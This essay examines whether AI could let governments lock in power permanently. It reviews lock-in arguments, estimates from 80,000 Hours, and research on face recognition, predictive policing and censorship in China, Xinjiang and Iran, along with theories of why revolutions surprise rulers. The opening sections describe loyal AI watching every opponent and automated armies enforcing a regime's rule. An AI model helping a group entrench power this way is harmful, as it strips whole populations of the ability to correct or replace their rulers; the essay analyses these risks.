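Natural disasters are a fairly small threat. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying civilisation for good. If that rate stayed constant, civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. A society run by AI should do better, because diseases would not infect its machines and it could use nuclear power if an asteroid or a supervolcano filled the sky with dust. In one or two billion years, the ageing sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life, so a regime would have to spread to other planets to last longer.

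If AI systems could do all of a regime's essential work, opponents at home could no longer harm it by refusing to cooperate. They would have to act against it, and the regime could assign a loyal AI to watch each of them. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour, so watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, several times the world's average income. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the yearly cost to about $880 per person.

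A dominant regime might not need to go so far. The paper suggests that the regime would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space. It could perhaps tolerate free speech if critics could not threaten it. The main uncertainty in the paper is cybersecurity, because a world that runs on one centralised system might be vulnerable to a single attack.

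Foreign rivals are a harder problem, but the assumption that the regime is already dominant largely removes them from the argument. Hanson finds a world of competing immortals easy to imagine and doubts that one power will take over. If he is right, a state that constantly resets its AI, duplicates its decisions and restricts research to stay stable may fall behind a rival that does not.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If growth keeps accelerating during that time, a country with a small lead could end up far richer than the rest. Major powers might also agree to create a world government to manage dangerous technologies. If that government had no competitors and used AI to enforce its constitution, the constitution could last an extremely long time.

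Lock-in might not require a single winner. MacAskill suggests that several regimes could each last indefinitely if defending territory became permanently much easier than attacking it. Such periods have ended in the past when someone invented a better weapon, as happened with castles, but there might be no better weapons left to invent once technology has matured. Two governments could also sign a treaty and build their automated armies so that neither government could break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such an agreement could bind both sides even if both came to regret it.

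A regime could solve these problems in stages. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government secure for 10 years uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. If each stage has a 95% chance of success, the government has about a 60% chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years. To have any chance of lasting forever, though, it would have to keep reducing the 5% risk of failure from one stage to the next.

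### Preserving a democracy

The same methods could protect free government. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say the goals an institution could preserve include making future decisions democratically. An automated army, for example, could refuse to take part in a coup and still obey an elected government. They think some stability of this kind may be necessary, since a society that is always open to change is vulnerable to someone who wants to end change for good.

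A guardian strong enough to stop every coup is strong enough to carry one out. Someone must also tell it what counts as a fair election, and a mistake in those instructions could last as long as the democracy. Hanson worries more generally that central powers created to prevent lock-in could cause it, because they would have to be strong enough to limit competition.

### How likely is it?

80,000 Hours estimates about a 0.3% chance that a leader or group uses technology to entrench its power permanently in roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The organisation is very uncertain about every figure, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

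| Assumption | Technology makes it possible | Someone tries | They succeed | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' figures | 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.3% |
| The technology almost certainly arrives | 90% | 25% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Someone almost certainly tries | 25% | 90% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Success is five times as likely | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Success is a fifth as likely | 25% | 25% | 1% | 0.06% |
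| The technology arrives and someone tries | 90% | 90% | 5% | 4% |

The 25% chance that someone tries looks low, because rulers have tried to keep power throughout history and a century would give many of them the opportunity. The calculation also seems to leave out one of 80,000 Hours' own scenarios, in which a government entrenches itself in a single large country without defeating its rivals. Such a regime would be less secure than a world government, but it might only need to deter invasion.

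MacAskill considers it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will shape the very long-term future. This does not necessarily contradict an estimate of 0.3%, because he counts any lasting influence, including good ones such as AI-enforced institutions based on the liberal values of the US Constitution. Finnveden and his co-authors expect a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a state it cannot leave to end up in one eventually, but that state could be a stable democracy or a stable dictatorship.

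80,000 Hours put the chance that an attempt at permanent rule would succeed at 5%, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. If other countries stopped resisting, or came to depend on the would-be ruler's AI, the estimate would have to rise.

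## Does digital surveillance suppress dissent in practice?

No government yet has the dependable AI that permanent rule would require. But many governments watch their people with cameras, phone records and software, and China has been building a national system for more than twenty years, so researchers can measure how such surveillance affects protest. It appears to reduce protest somewhat, mainly by helping police find particular people. It has not prevented mass protests when anger was widespread, and rulers have then resorted to concessions or killing.

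### Face recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of records from China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. The first listed 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, which an automated database had extracted from news reports. The second contained almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that police and other public security bodies had signed with makers of face-recognition software.

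Police bought more of this software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. They later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

Police buy the software where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to tell whether the software reduces protest. A simple comparison could show more protest in the places with the most AI, even if the AI was reducing it.

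The economists used the weather to get around this problem. Rain or thunder can affect whether people protest today, but it has no influence on what the police bought last year. From 18 weather measurements and their combinations, a statistical procedure picked out the conditions that best predicted unrest in a prefecture, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The economists then estimated an equation of this form:

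unrest = a × (AI stock) + b × (weather) + c × (weather × AI stock) + other factors

Here b is the extra unrest that comes with protest-friendly weather, and c is how much that extra unrest changes where police already own more AI. The estimate of c was negative, with one standard deviation more AI cutting the weather's effect by a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by half. If protest-friendly weather normally added eight incidents, it would add about six in the first case and four in the second. Cameras without the AI made no clear difference.

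To check whether prefectures that buy a lot of AI are simply better run, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis as a placebo test, using AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services. This AI did not weaken the link between weather and unrest, and neither did a prefecture's past unrest or its leaders' career incentives.

The news data are a weaker point because officials who buy more surveillance might also keep more protests out of the news, which would make the software look more effective than it is. The economists reply that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. The result is also narrow, since the software limited the increase in unrest when conditions favoured protest but made little difference otherwise.

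The economists say only that AI supplies part of the state's power to coerce, not that China's political stability rests mainly on it. They also found that repression helps pay for better tools. Companies that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The economists suggest that autocracy and AI could keep strengthening each other in this way, though they note that autocracies also discourage innovation, for example by seizing successful firms.

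The software in this study dates from the 2010s and mainly matched faces. Current AI models can also read messages and summarise everything the police hold on a person, so the estimates may be too low for today's systems. But the effect of surveillance may also wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that constant monitoring in China makes people follow rules in daily life, but that this effect weakens as they get used to the cameras and reassess the risks of disobeying. If so, studies of recently installed systems will overstate their lasting effect.

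### Arrests in place of benefits

Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, starts from the problem that dictators do not know which of their subjects are determined opponents. A dictator who cannot identify them can still win over moderates by providing services and economic growth that benefit everyone, and without moderates the determined opponents will struggle to organise a large protest. Once surveillance identifies those opponents, arresting them is cheaper than keeping the whole population content.

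Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that China's central government approved in 2001. It began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had the system with changes in those that didn't have it yet. For example, if political arrests rose by five in the first group and by two in the second, Xu would attribute the difference of three arrests to the system.

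Counties with the system spent more on public security and held more political prisoners. They spent less on welfare and agriculture and provided fewer other public goods. Xu concludes that citizens of a dictatorship are worse off when their government is better informed. The comparison assumes that the two groups of counties would have changed in similar ways without the system, which may be wrong if the ministry gave it first to places where it expected trouble. Xu found similar results with other methods that address this problem.

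This strategy is risky for a government because arresting the people most likely to lead a protest gives everyone else more to complain about.

### Protest under surveillance

People in China continue to protest in large numbers. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), which gathers reports from news outlets, civil society groups and Chinese social media, has recorded 15,820 acts of dissent since June 2022, including more than 5,000 in 2025. A Sky News analysis, reported by Tibetan Review, found that the count for the first eleven months of 2025 was 48% higher than a year earlier.

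The count then fell to 846 in the second quarter of 2026, 45% lower than a year earlier. Freedom House attributes much of the fall to censorship. In February, China's internet regulator had told social media platforms to remove posts that "incite negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half. Censors were already removing protest posts before then. An earlier issue of Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* found that two-thirds of the 2,970 Douyin protest posts it examined from the second half of 2025 had disappeared.

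The monitor can therefore show that protest continues, but it is a poor guide to whether it is rising or falling. It also cannot show how many protests there would have been without surveillance. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) cite the monitor's figures as evidence of the limits of digital control, but accept that surveillance may be preventing some dissent.

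Most of the protests concern local grievances. In the second quarter of 2026, homeowners led 36% of them, often over the fees of property-management companies, and workers led 24%. Such protests rarely threaten the Communist Party's rule, but they can grow quickly. In August 2025, police in the town of Jiangyou cracked down on hundreds of people protesting against officials' weak response to the bullying of a teenage girl. Thousands came out that evening, and some chanted "give us back democracy". In Chongqing in June 2026, police detained several people protesting against a man who had killed cats and dogs. The detentions drew more residents to the protest, which police ended after four days.

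The White Paper protests of November 2022 were a much more serious challenge. For almost three years, China had enforced strict covid lockdowns, partly through a phone app that gave each person a green, yellow or red health code. Officials in Henan province reportedly misused the app by turning bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. In late November, a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and many Chinese people blamed lockdown barriers for trapping them. Crowds gathered in several cities holding blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without any words to censor. Some protesters called for the country's leader, Xi Jinping, to resign.

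On 7 December the government dropped most of its covid restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) note in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the government was also under economic and administrative strain, so the protests were probably only one reason for the change. Police then detained some of the participants, and censors suppressed discussion of what had happened. The protesters exercised real agency in helping to change a policy that governed daily life for 1.4 billion people, but they had no comparable influence over who ruled them.

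### Does being watched make people rebel?

Surveillance can frighten people into silence, but it can also make them angry. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests*, studied the secret police in Upper Silesia, a region of communist Poland with 297 municipalities. Each additional officer in a community was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage. They measured sabotage by how many people refused to do "voluntary" work on Saturdays.

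They propose two explanations. The first is anger, the emotion most closely associated with surveillance in the testimonies of 62 dissidents. The second is that anyone might be an informer, so opponents of the regime had a reason to prove their opposition in public. One man answered rumours that he was a spy by going on hunger strike. Sabotage may have fallen because the protest movement told its members to stay within the law and give the police no excuse for violence.

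Secret police go where they expect opposition, so these figures alone do not show that surveillance caused the protests. To deal with this, Hager and Krakowski used the Catholic Church's assignment of priests to parishes. The police recruited some priests as spies but not others, and they could watch a community more closely if its priest cooperated. This method originally supported the claim that surveillance increased protest. But in a 2024 correction, Hager and Krakowski reported that they had left control variables out of one stage of the calculation. Fixing the error reduced the estimated effect on protest from 0.154 to 0.038, and it was no longer statistically significant. The effect on sabotage remained. The claim that surveillance provokes protest therefore rests mainly on the original correlation and the dissidents' testimony.

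Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch found a different effect when they studied the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. They compared areas with more and fewer informers and found that heavier spying reduced people's trust in one another. Since protesters need to trust each other, this should help a regime. But the Stasi also shows that information may do little to protect a regime in a crisis. By 1989 it had about 90,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million people. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway, and the authorities did not open fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

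Cameras may anger people less than informers do. In experiments described in Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022), Xu found that digital and in-person surveillance both deter Chinese people from taking part in politics. Because digital surveillance intrudes less on people's lives, Xu expects that governments can expand it quickly without much resistance. Poland's experience may therefore be a poor guide to modern China. Carrozza and colleagues are less sure, because people who know that the state is watching and censoring them may trust it less, and lower trust tends to go with more protest.

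### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in the far west of China, is the strongest example of a government using digital surveillance to subdue a whole population. The main target was the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of about 11 million. The region had deadly riots in 2009 and a series of attacks in the following years. From 2016, the authorities built a system that combined biometric records, phone tracking and AI risk scores with a dense network of checkpoints and police posts.

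In Xinjiang, a central database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform flagged people for police to investigate. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to it and found that the reasons for suspicion included using too much electricity and avoiding the front door. According to internal documents that a consortium of investigative journalists published the same year, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training" camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Outside researchers commonly estimate that the camps held about a million people at their peak. Xinjiang has less than 2% of China's population, but it accounted for about a fifth of the country's criminal arrests in 2017.

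The Chinese government says that the camps offered voluntary job training and that the region has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016. Open protest by Uyghurs has almost disappeared. When residents of Ürümqi marched against the lockdown in 2022, most of them appeared to be Han Chinese, the country's ethnic majority.

The government achieved this control through mass imprisonment and used technology to help choose the prisoners. Nobody can say how much of the effect was due to the technology, because the cameras, the camps and the extra police all arrived at about the same time. But the database let officials sort through millions of people, which would have been very hard with paper files. They could tolerate many mistakes because they were willing to lock up harmless people.

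The system was also expensive. According to the researcher Adrian Zenz, Xinjiang's spending on domestic security nearly doubled in 2017 to about 58 billion yuan, or roughly 2,400 yuan ($350) per resident. Spending at that rate nationwide would have totaled about 3.3 trillion yuan, 4% of China's economic output that year and nearly three times its actual domestic security spending. A determined government could afford that, but it might find it harder to recruit police who would treat the majority, including their own families, the same way.

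### Iran's uprising of January 2026

After the 2022 protests over the compulsory headscarf, Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women with uncovered hair, but many women continued to defy the law. According to Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population*, the state can often identify people without advanced face recognition by linking images from traffic and bank cameras to identity cards, SIM cards and location data.

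None of this prevented an uprising. Protests over rising prices and a collapsing currency began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces and more than 200 cities. CircleID's *Iran expands digital dragnet after crushing protests* reports that some participants received text messages telling them that the authorities had recorded their presence at an illegal gathering. The crowds kept growing until 8 and 9 January, when hundreds of thousands of people, and by some accounts millions, were on the streets.

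Security forces then began killing on a scale unseen in earlier Iranian protests. They fired shotguns and rifles into crowds, in some places from rooftops. The government put the death toll at 3,117. Iran Human Rights has documented more than 4,200 deaths, and the Human Rights Activists News Agency has counted 7,007. Both groups call their figures minimums, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the total may exceed 30,000. Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران* reports that 91% of the deaths Iran Human Rights could date happened on those two days.

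On 8 January the government also cut off nearly all digital communication. Many of the people who came out the next day did not know how many had died the night before. According to a UN fact-finding mission's report, summarised by the Center for Human Rights in Iran (2026), the shutdown lasted nearly five months, the longest national shutdown on record. It made it harder for people to organise or tell the world what was happening, but the government also gave up much of what it could have learned from their phones.

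Surveillance became more useful to the Iranian authorities after shooting had cleared protesters from the streets. Ynet's *Iran's crackdown continues* reported in February that the authorities had searched footage from street cameras, shop cameras and drones to trace protesters to their homes and workplaces. One group counted more than 50,000 arrests. The Straits Times' *US-Israeli war created 'horrific' situation for Iranians* cites Amnesty International's findings that, by mid-November, Iran had executed at least 39 people in connection with the protests and pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns were patrolling the streets. Courts were still upholding death sentences in December. VOA's *Iran's Supreme Court upholds death sentence for another January 2026 protester* describes the case of a 22-year-old rapper, in which the evidence against him included writing slogans on walls.

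The regime has also survived a war. US and Israeli strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, and a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him eight days later. According to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei* (2026), the new leader has not appeared in public since, and the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's main military force, have gained influence. The Islamic Republic has so far lasted because enough armed men were willing to shoot, and its cameras did not remove the need for them to do so.

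### Selling surveillance abroad

Chinese companies sell cameras, face recognition and "safe city" systems around the world. In the study by Beraja and colleagues, winning a police contract after local unrest roughly tripled a company's chance of starting to export. The buyers include Myanmar's military government, but the systems have also drawn interest in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia, where voters can still remove governments.

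In an article for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Carrozza and colleagues suggest that governments only now becoming autocratic may gain more from AI than established autocracies do. China spent decades building up neighbourhood committees, local police stations and networks of informers before it added digital tools. A government without such a network once had little chance of monitoring its whole population, but it can now buy important parts of the system ready-made. The equipment may also outlast the government that bought it, because a face-recognition network is difficult to remove once it is connected to a national identity database.

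There is some evidence for this view. In a later paper on trade in AI, Beraja and his co-authors found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest, and that these imports coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions. The paper does not show that the technology caused the decline, because leaders who are already weakening institutions such as the courts may also want more surveillance.

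A government that buys surveillance equipment may also gain less control than it expects if it lacks the staff to act on what the equipment collects. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest in China's prefectures, and China's software works alongside large numbers of officials who can act on its results.

### Do digital autocracies last longer?

Most of this research measures protest, but a regime can survive many protests or fall to a coup without any. A few researchers have studied survival directly. In *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an essay posted online by Diễn Đàn, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright recall the hopes of the early 2010s, when social media helped protesters remove long-standing rulers in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen. They argue that autocrats have since learned to use the same technology against their opponents. Of the 91 dictatorships they examined,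 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and those that survived had used significantly more digital repression on average.

This pattern fits the idea that digital repression helps regimes survive, but there are other explanations. Rich and well-organised governments can afford more surveillance, and they would probably last longer than other governments even without it. A regime that fell in 2003 also could not have bought the surveillance tools available in 2017. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a survey of research on digital dictatorship, calls for more comparisons between countries.

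Even a regime that surveillance made much safer could be far from permanent, and researchers would need a much longer record to show otherwise. Suppose they followed 50 digital autocracies and none fell. If each had a constant 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, independent of the others, the chance of seeing no collapse in N years of combined rule would be 0.999^N. This drops below 5% only after about 3,000 years of combined rule. Researchers would therefore have to watch all 50 regimes for 60 years to be reasonably confident that the annual risk was below 0.1%. They still would not know whether the risk would keep falling, as it must for a regime to have any chance of lasting forever.

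## Can a ruler know what a watched population thinks?

Cameras and phone records show police where people go and whom they meet. A ruler who wants to prevent an uprising also needs to know who opposes the government and who would join a revolt. People under an oppressive government have good reason to hide both. The historian Yuval Noah Harari expects AI to solve this problem and turn gathering all information in one place, a weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, into a strength. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, replies that AI trained on what frightened people say will miss what they are afraid to say. If Farrell is right, even a regime with very good surveillance technology can still be surprised by its population.

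### False alarms and missed opponents

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system for predicting who is dangerous creates a "calibration dilemma". The software estimates how risky each person is, and officials must decide what score justifies action. With a low threshold, police will harass or imprison many harmless people, who then have a grievance against the government, while a high threshold lets real opponents escape notice and organise.

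The dilemma is worst when real opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are threats. Suppose it flags 99% of threats and clears 99% of everyone else. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. If an officer needed two days to check each case, checking them all would take about 90 officers a year. The same error rate would produce 14 million false alarms in a country of 1.4 billion people.

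According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, "no amount of processing power" can change this arithmetic. That is true of a single test with a fixed error rate, but police can test people more than once. They might check phone records, then camera footage, then reports from neighbours. If each test is 99% accurate and the tests' errors are independent, all three will flag about one innocent person and nearly all ten threats. The table compares this with a case in which one false alarm in ten comes from something that misleads every test.

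| Tests that must all flag a person | Threats found, out of ten | Innocent people flagged if errors are unrelated | Innocent people flagged if one false alarm in ten recurs on every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 1,080 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 1,000 |

A lawyer who defends dissidents would cause such a recurring error. She phones and meets them, and her neighbours notice, so every test makes her look like an opponent, and more tests of the same kind will not clear her. The usefulness of repeated testing therefore depends on how often errors recur, which cannot be determined by arithmetic alone. More capable software could remove some of these errors, for example by working out why the lawyer makes those calls.

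Anastasopoulos and Lian have a stronger argument, which is that people adapt. Once police rely on a sign of disloyalty, opponents learn to avoid showing it. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. Yi-Ling Liu's book *The Wall Dancers*, discussed in The New Republic's *Lessons from China’s Delicate Dance of Censorship and Expression*, describes a generation of Chinese internet users who learned to speak in code. But someone who leaves their phone at home to avoid being tracked is also harder to invite to a protest, and evasion can itself look suspicious, as it did to the police in Xinjiang.

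A regime may also be willing to punish innocent people. Ten thousand wrongful arrests would be a disaster for a government that depends on consent, but they are 1% of the population in the example, and the authorities in Xinjiang accepted a far higher share. Fear would still deter opposition at that error rate, because an opponent would face a 99% chance of punishment and an obedient citizen a 1% chance.

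It is unclear whether false alarms provoke a backlash. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a cycle of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens its controls, meets anger and abruptly loosens them. Their main example is the end of China's covid lockdowns after the White Paper protests. But the lockdowns confined hundreds of millions of people to stop a virus, so they are an imperfect guide to how people would react if police wrongly arrested a small minority as dissidents. By contrast, *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) cites research suggesting that people come to see censorship as normal when censors also remove a lot of non-political material.

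### The Henan health codes

Officials can distort the information a surveillance system gives a ruler. Central governments often judge lower officials by statistics because full audits are expensive, and *Juking the Stats* explains how this can lead those officials to manipulate the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect security data to be manipulated too. Officials under orders to keep the peace have a reason to hide unrest, while those under orders to be vigilant have a reason to exaggerate threats. Companies that sell the software may also overstate its reliability.

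In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan tampered with covid health codes so openly that the whole country noticed. The colour of a person's code was meant to reflect their risk of carrying the virus, and a red code could bar them from trains and public buildings or confine them to their home. In April, several rural banks in Henan stopped customers from withdrawing their savings amid a corruption scandal. Depositors from around the country planned to go to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. In June, many of them found their codes had turned red, although they had no known contact with the virus.

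The depositors complained online, and Chinese news outlets covered the story. An official inquiry found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and the city punished five of those responsible. On 10 July, hundreds of depositors protested outside a branch of the central bank in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes attacked them. The next day the authorities announced they would begin repaying customers with smaller deposits.

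Henan has nearly 100 million people, so 1,317 false entries hardly affected the accuracy of its health data. They did damage public trust, because people who had accepted the health code as a medical measure now knew that an official could use it against them. The episode also shows how public complaints can help a central government learn about abuses by its own staff. A stricter censor would have removed those complaints.

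### Why revolutions come as a surprise

Even a perfect list of active opponents would leave out most of the people who might take part in a revolution. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) examines the much larger group who dislike the government but say nothing. Kuran calls their behaviour preference falsification, which means publicly professing a view one does not hold, out of fear or for advantage. If enough people do it, a widely hated government looks popular to its rulers, foreign observers and the people who hate it.

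In Kuran's model, each person chooses which side to support in public. They consider how others will treat them, which depends on the size of each side, and how much they dislike pretending. A person sides with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

S is the share of people a person expects to side with the opposition. F is the social reward for supporting the opposition, and f is the social reward for supporting the government. Each grows with the number of people on that side. The person's private view is x, which runs from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and N is the satisfaction of taking a public position close to that view. People with a high x will speak out when S is still small, while others wait until it is larger.

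Everyone therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must protest before they will join. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how much can depend on one person's threshold. In a version of its example, 100 people stand in a square. One will protest alone, two will each join once two others are protesting, and the remaining 97 need 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 99. Only the first person protests, because everyone else needs to see at least two protesters. If one of the two people who needed two others had needed only one, all 100 would have ended up protesting.

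Then police detain a cousin of one of the two people who needed two companions, and that person becomes angry enough to join a single protester. Those two bring in the other person who needed two, those three bring in the person who needed three, and so on until all 100 have joined. The average threshold has fallen only from 49.51 to 49.50, so a completely honest opinion poll would have shown almost no change.

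People's expectations about how many others will support the opposition can matter as much as their anger. In one of Kuran's worked examples, the opposition loses all its support if people expect less than 20% of the population to back it, but gains everyone's support if they expect more. In another, nobody supports the opposition in public, even though a fifth of the population privately wants everything it proposes.

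Kuran published the theory in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, to explain why well-informed people fail to see revolutions coming. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, the CIA judged in a study that the Shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates the following spring that the Shah would survive. In early 1917, weeks before the Russian Revolution began, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before it came.

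The theory is hard to test, because nobody can observe people's thresholds before a crisis. It is also consistent with some hated governments surviving. Violence raises thresholds, so a government that shoots demonstrators can stop a protest it failed to foresee.

In Granovetter's square, police could prevent the protest by arresting the one person willing to start it. But real people sometimes act out of character. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members had a small chance of joining before their threshold was reached or staying out afterwards. Protests could then begin even in groups with nobody willing to go first, and chance behaviour mattered more as groups grew. Arresting leaders would therefore be a less reliable way to prevent protests. However, the outcome was also easier to predict, because it depended less on any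 single person and more on how strongly the group felt. A ruler with a good measure of public anger might get more warning than Granovetter's example suggests.

### What censorship hides from the censor

A government that punishes people for expressing that anger has difficulty measuring it. Farrell points out that authoritarian governments run opinion polls whose results only officials see, and set up petition systems, to learn about discontent without letting discontented people learn about each other.

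In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether AI can solve this problem. He took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. This let him approximate the methods of real censors and test how well AI learns to recognise sensitive posts when censorship has already shaped its training data.

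The AI became less accurate as censorship and repression increased. Its accuracy fell further during political crises, when people began to say what they really thought. Farrell reports that adding more censored posts, even in very large quantities, barely improved its accuracy. Adding uncensored posts on similar subjects by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it significantly. In an earlier abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, Yang called the problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which more repression leaves less information for the AI that is supposed to make repression effective.

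More data may not help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one post in 100 would criticise the country's leader if people felt free to do so. A sample of 10 million posts would then contain 100,000 examples for the AI to learn from. If fear reduces criticism to one post in 100,000, the sample contains only 100 examples, most of them in coded language. Collecting ten times as many posts yields 1,000 examples, again mostly coded. When a crisis comes and people start to write plainly, the AI will have been trained on very little writing like theirs.

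Yang's experiment was about censoring posts, which is easier than finding out what people believe. A government that cannot pick out dangerous messages can instead block all messages, as Iran did in January 2026, but then it can no longer see what people are saying.

The Twitter result suggests an easier remedy, using data from democracies. Yang and Roberts argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that such data makes AI more useful for repression elsewhere. Large language models already learn from text from many countries, so a regime that adopts one gets some of this benefit without collecting any data. Farrell adds that Chinese speakers abroad do not talk exactly as people in China would if they were free, so the remedy is only partial. It would also weaken over time under a world government of the kind Caplan fears, because the archives of free speech that the government inherited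 would contain less and less about current grievances.

### Obedience to an imagined watcher

A ruler can get a good deal of obedience without knowing what anyone thinks, as long as people believe he might know. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a circular prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could look into any cell. Prisoners could not tell when he was watching, so they would have to behave as if he always was. Anastasopoulos argues in the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* that much of AI's value to authoritarian leaders comes from a similar belief, which he calls a bluff.

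A government can save a lot of work by making people think it watches more than it does. If police read 2% of private messages but people believe they read half, people will censor themselves as though the police had 25 times as many readers. But people may find out. A man who sends a forbidden joke and hears nothing from the police has some evidence that the risk is lower than he thought, and so do the friends he tells. Many Iranian women learned this by going out without headscarves despite the government's cameras. If such a discovery becomes common knowledge, it can lower many people's protest thresholds at the same time, which is how the sudden collapses Kuran describes begin.

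Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite experiments on "algorithm aversion", in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Those people were free to ignore its advice, but someone with a red health code has to deal with a guard at the station. An unreliable system can be more frightening than an accurate one, because no behaviour seems entirely safe.

The bluff also misleads the ruler, because frightened people pretend to be loyal and compliance figures then exaggerate his support. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* describes methods of control that do not depend on fear, such as making information slow or awkward to reach, or burying it under pro-government material. These methods can work without people noticing them, so they are less likely to cause a backlash.

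Cheaper AI could mean that rulers no longer need to bluff about how much they watch. Police once needed a person to read each intercepted letter, but software can now read almost any number of messages, so people who test the limits may find that they really are being watched.

### Can newer AI infer what people hide?

Yang's experiment dealt with individual posts, but a current language model can read years of a person's messages and compare them with purchases, journeys and contacts. Someone who never criticises the government may still stop phoning a friend after the friend's arrest, or ask a chatbot how to move money abroad. Keeping up a pretence across all these records is much harder than avoiding a few forbidden words. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* describes both the fear that powerful AI could make repressive governments extremely hard to overthrow and the hope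 that chatbots will weaken dictatorships because they are difficult to censor.

To learn which habits reveal hidden opposition, an AI system needs examples of people whose real views are known. A repressive government has few such examples because its citizens also lie to pollsters, but an uprising can supply more. Barbera (2019) presents a model in which mass protests reveal more than social media about who would join a revolt, because marching demands more of people than posting. Governments in the model learn from protests too. After the shootings of January 2026, Iran's authorities used camera footage to trace protesters to their homes. Such records could be used to train software to look for people who resemble the protesters but stayed indoors. A crisis makes a censor's AI less accurate at the time, but a regime that survives it may be better informed before the next one.

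The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect, and it does not show that governments can yet forecast unrest reliably. In Jiangyou in August 2025 and in Chongqing in June 2026, Chinese police acted against small protests and brought larger crowds onto the streets. Despite having some of the world's most extensive surveillance, they misjudged how the neighbours would react. In Iran, warning texts to people at illegal gatherings did not stop the January crowds from growing. But these are all cases in which control visibly failed. A government that forecasts unrest correctly can prevent a protest with a quiet concession or a few early arrests, so its successes are harder to observe.

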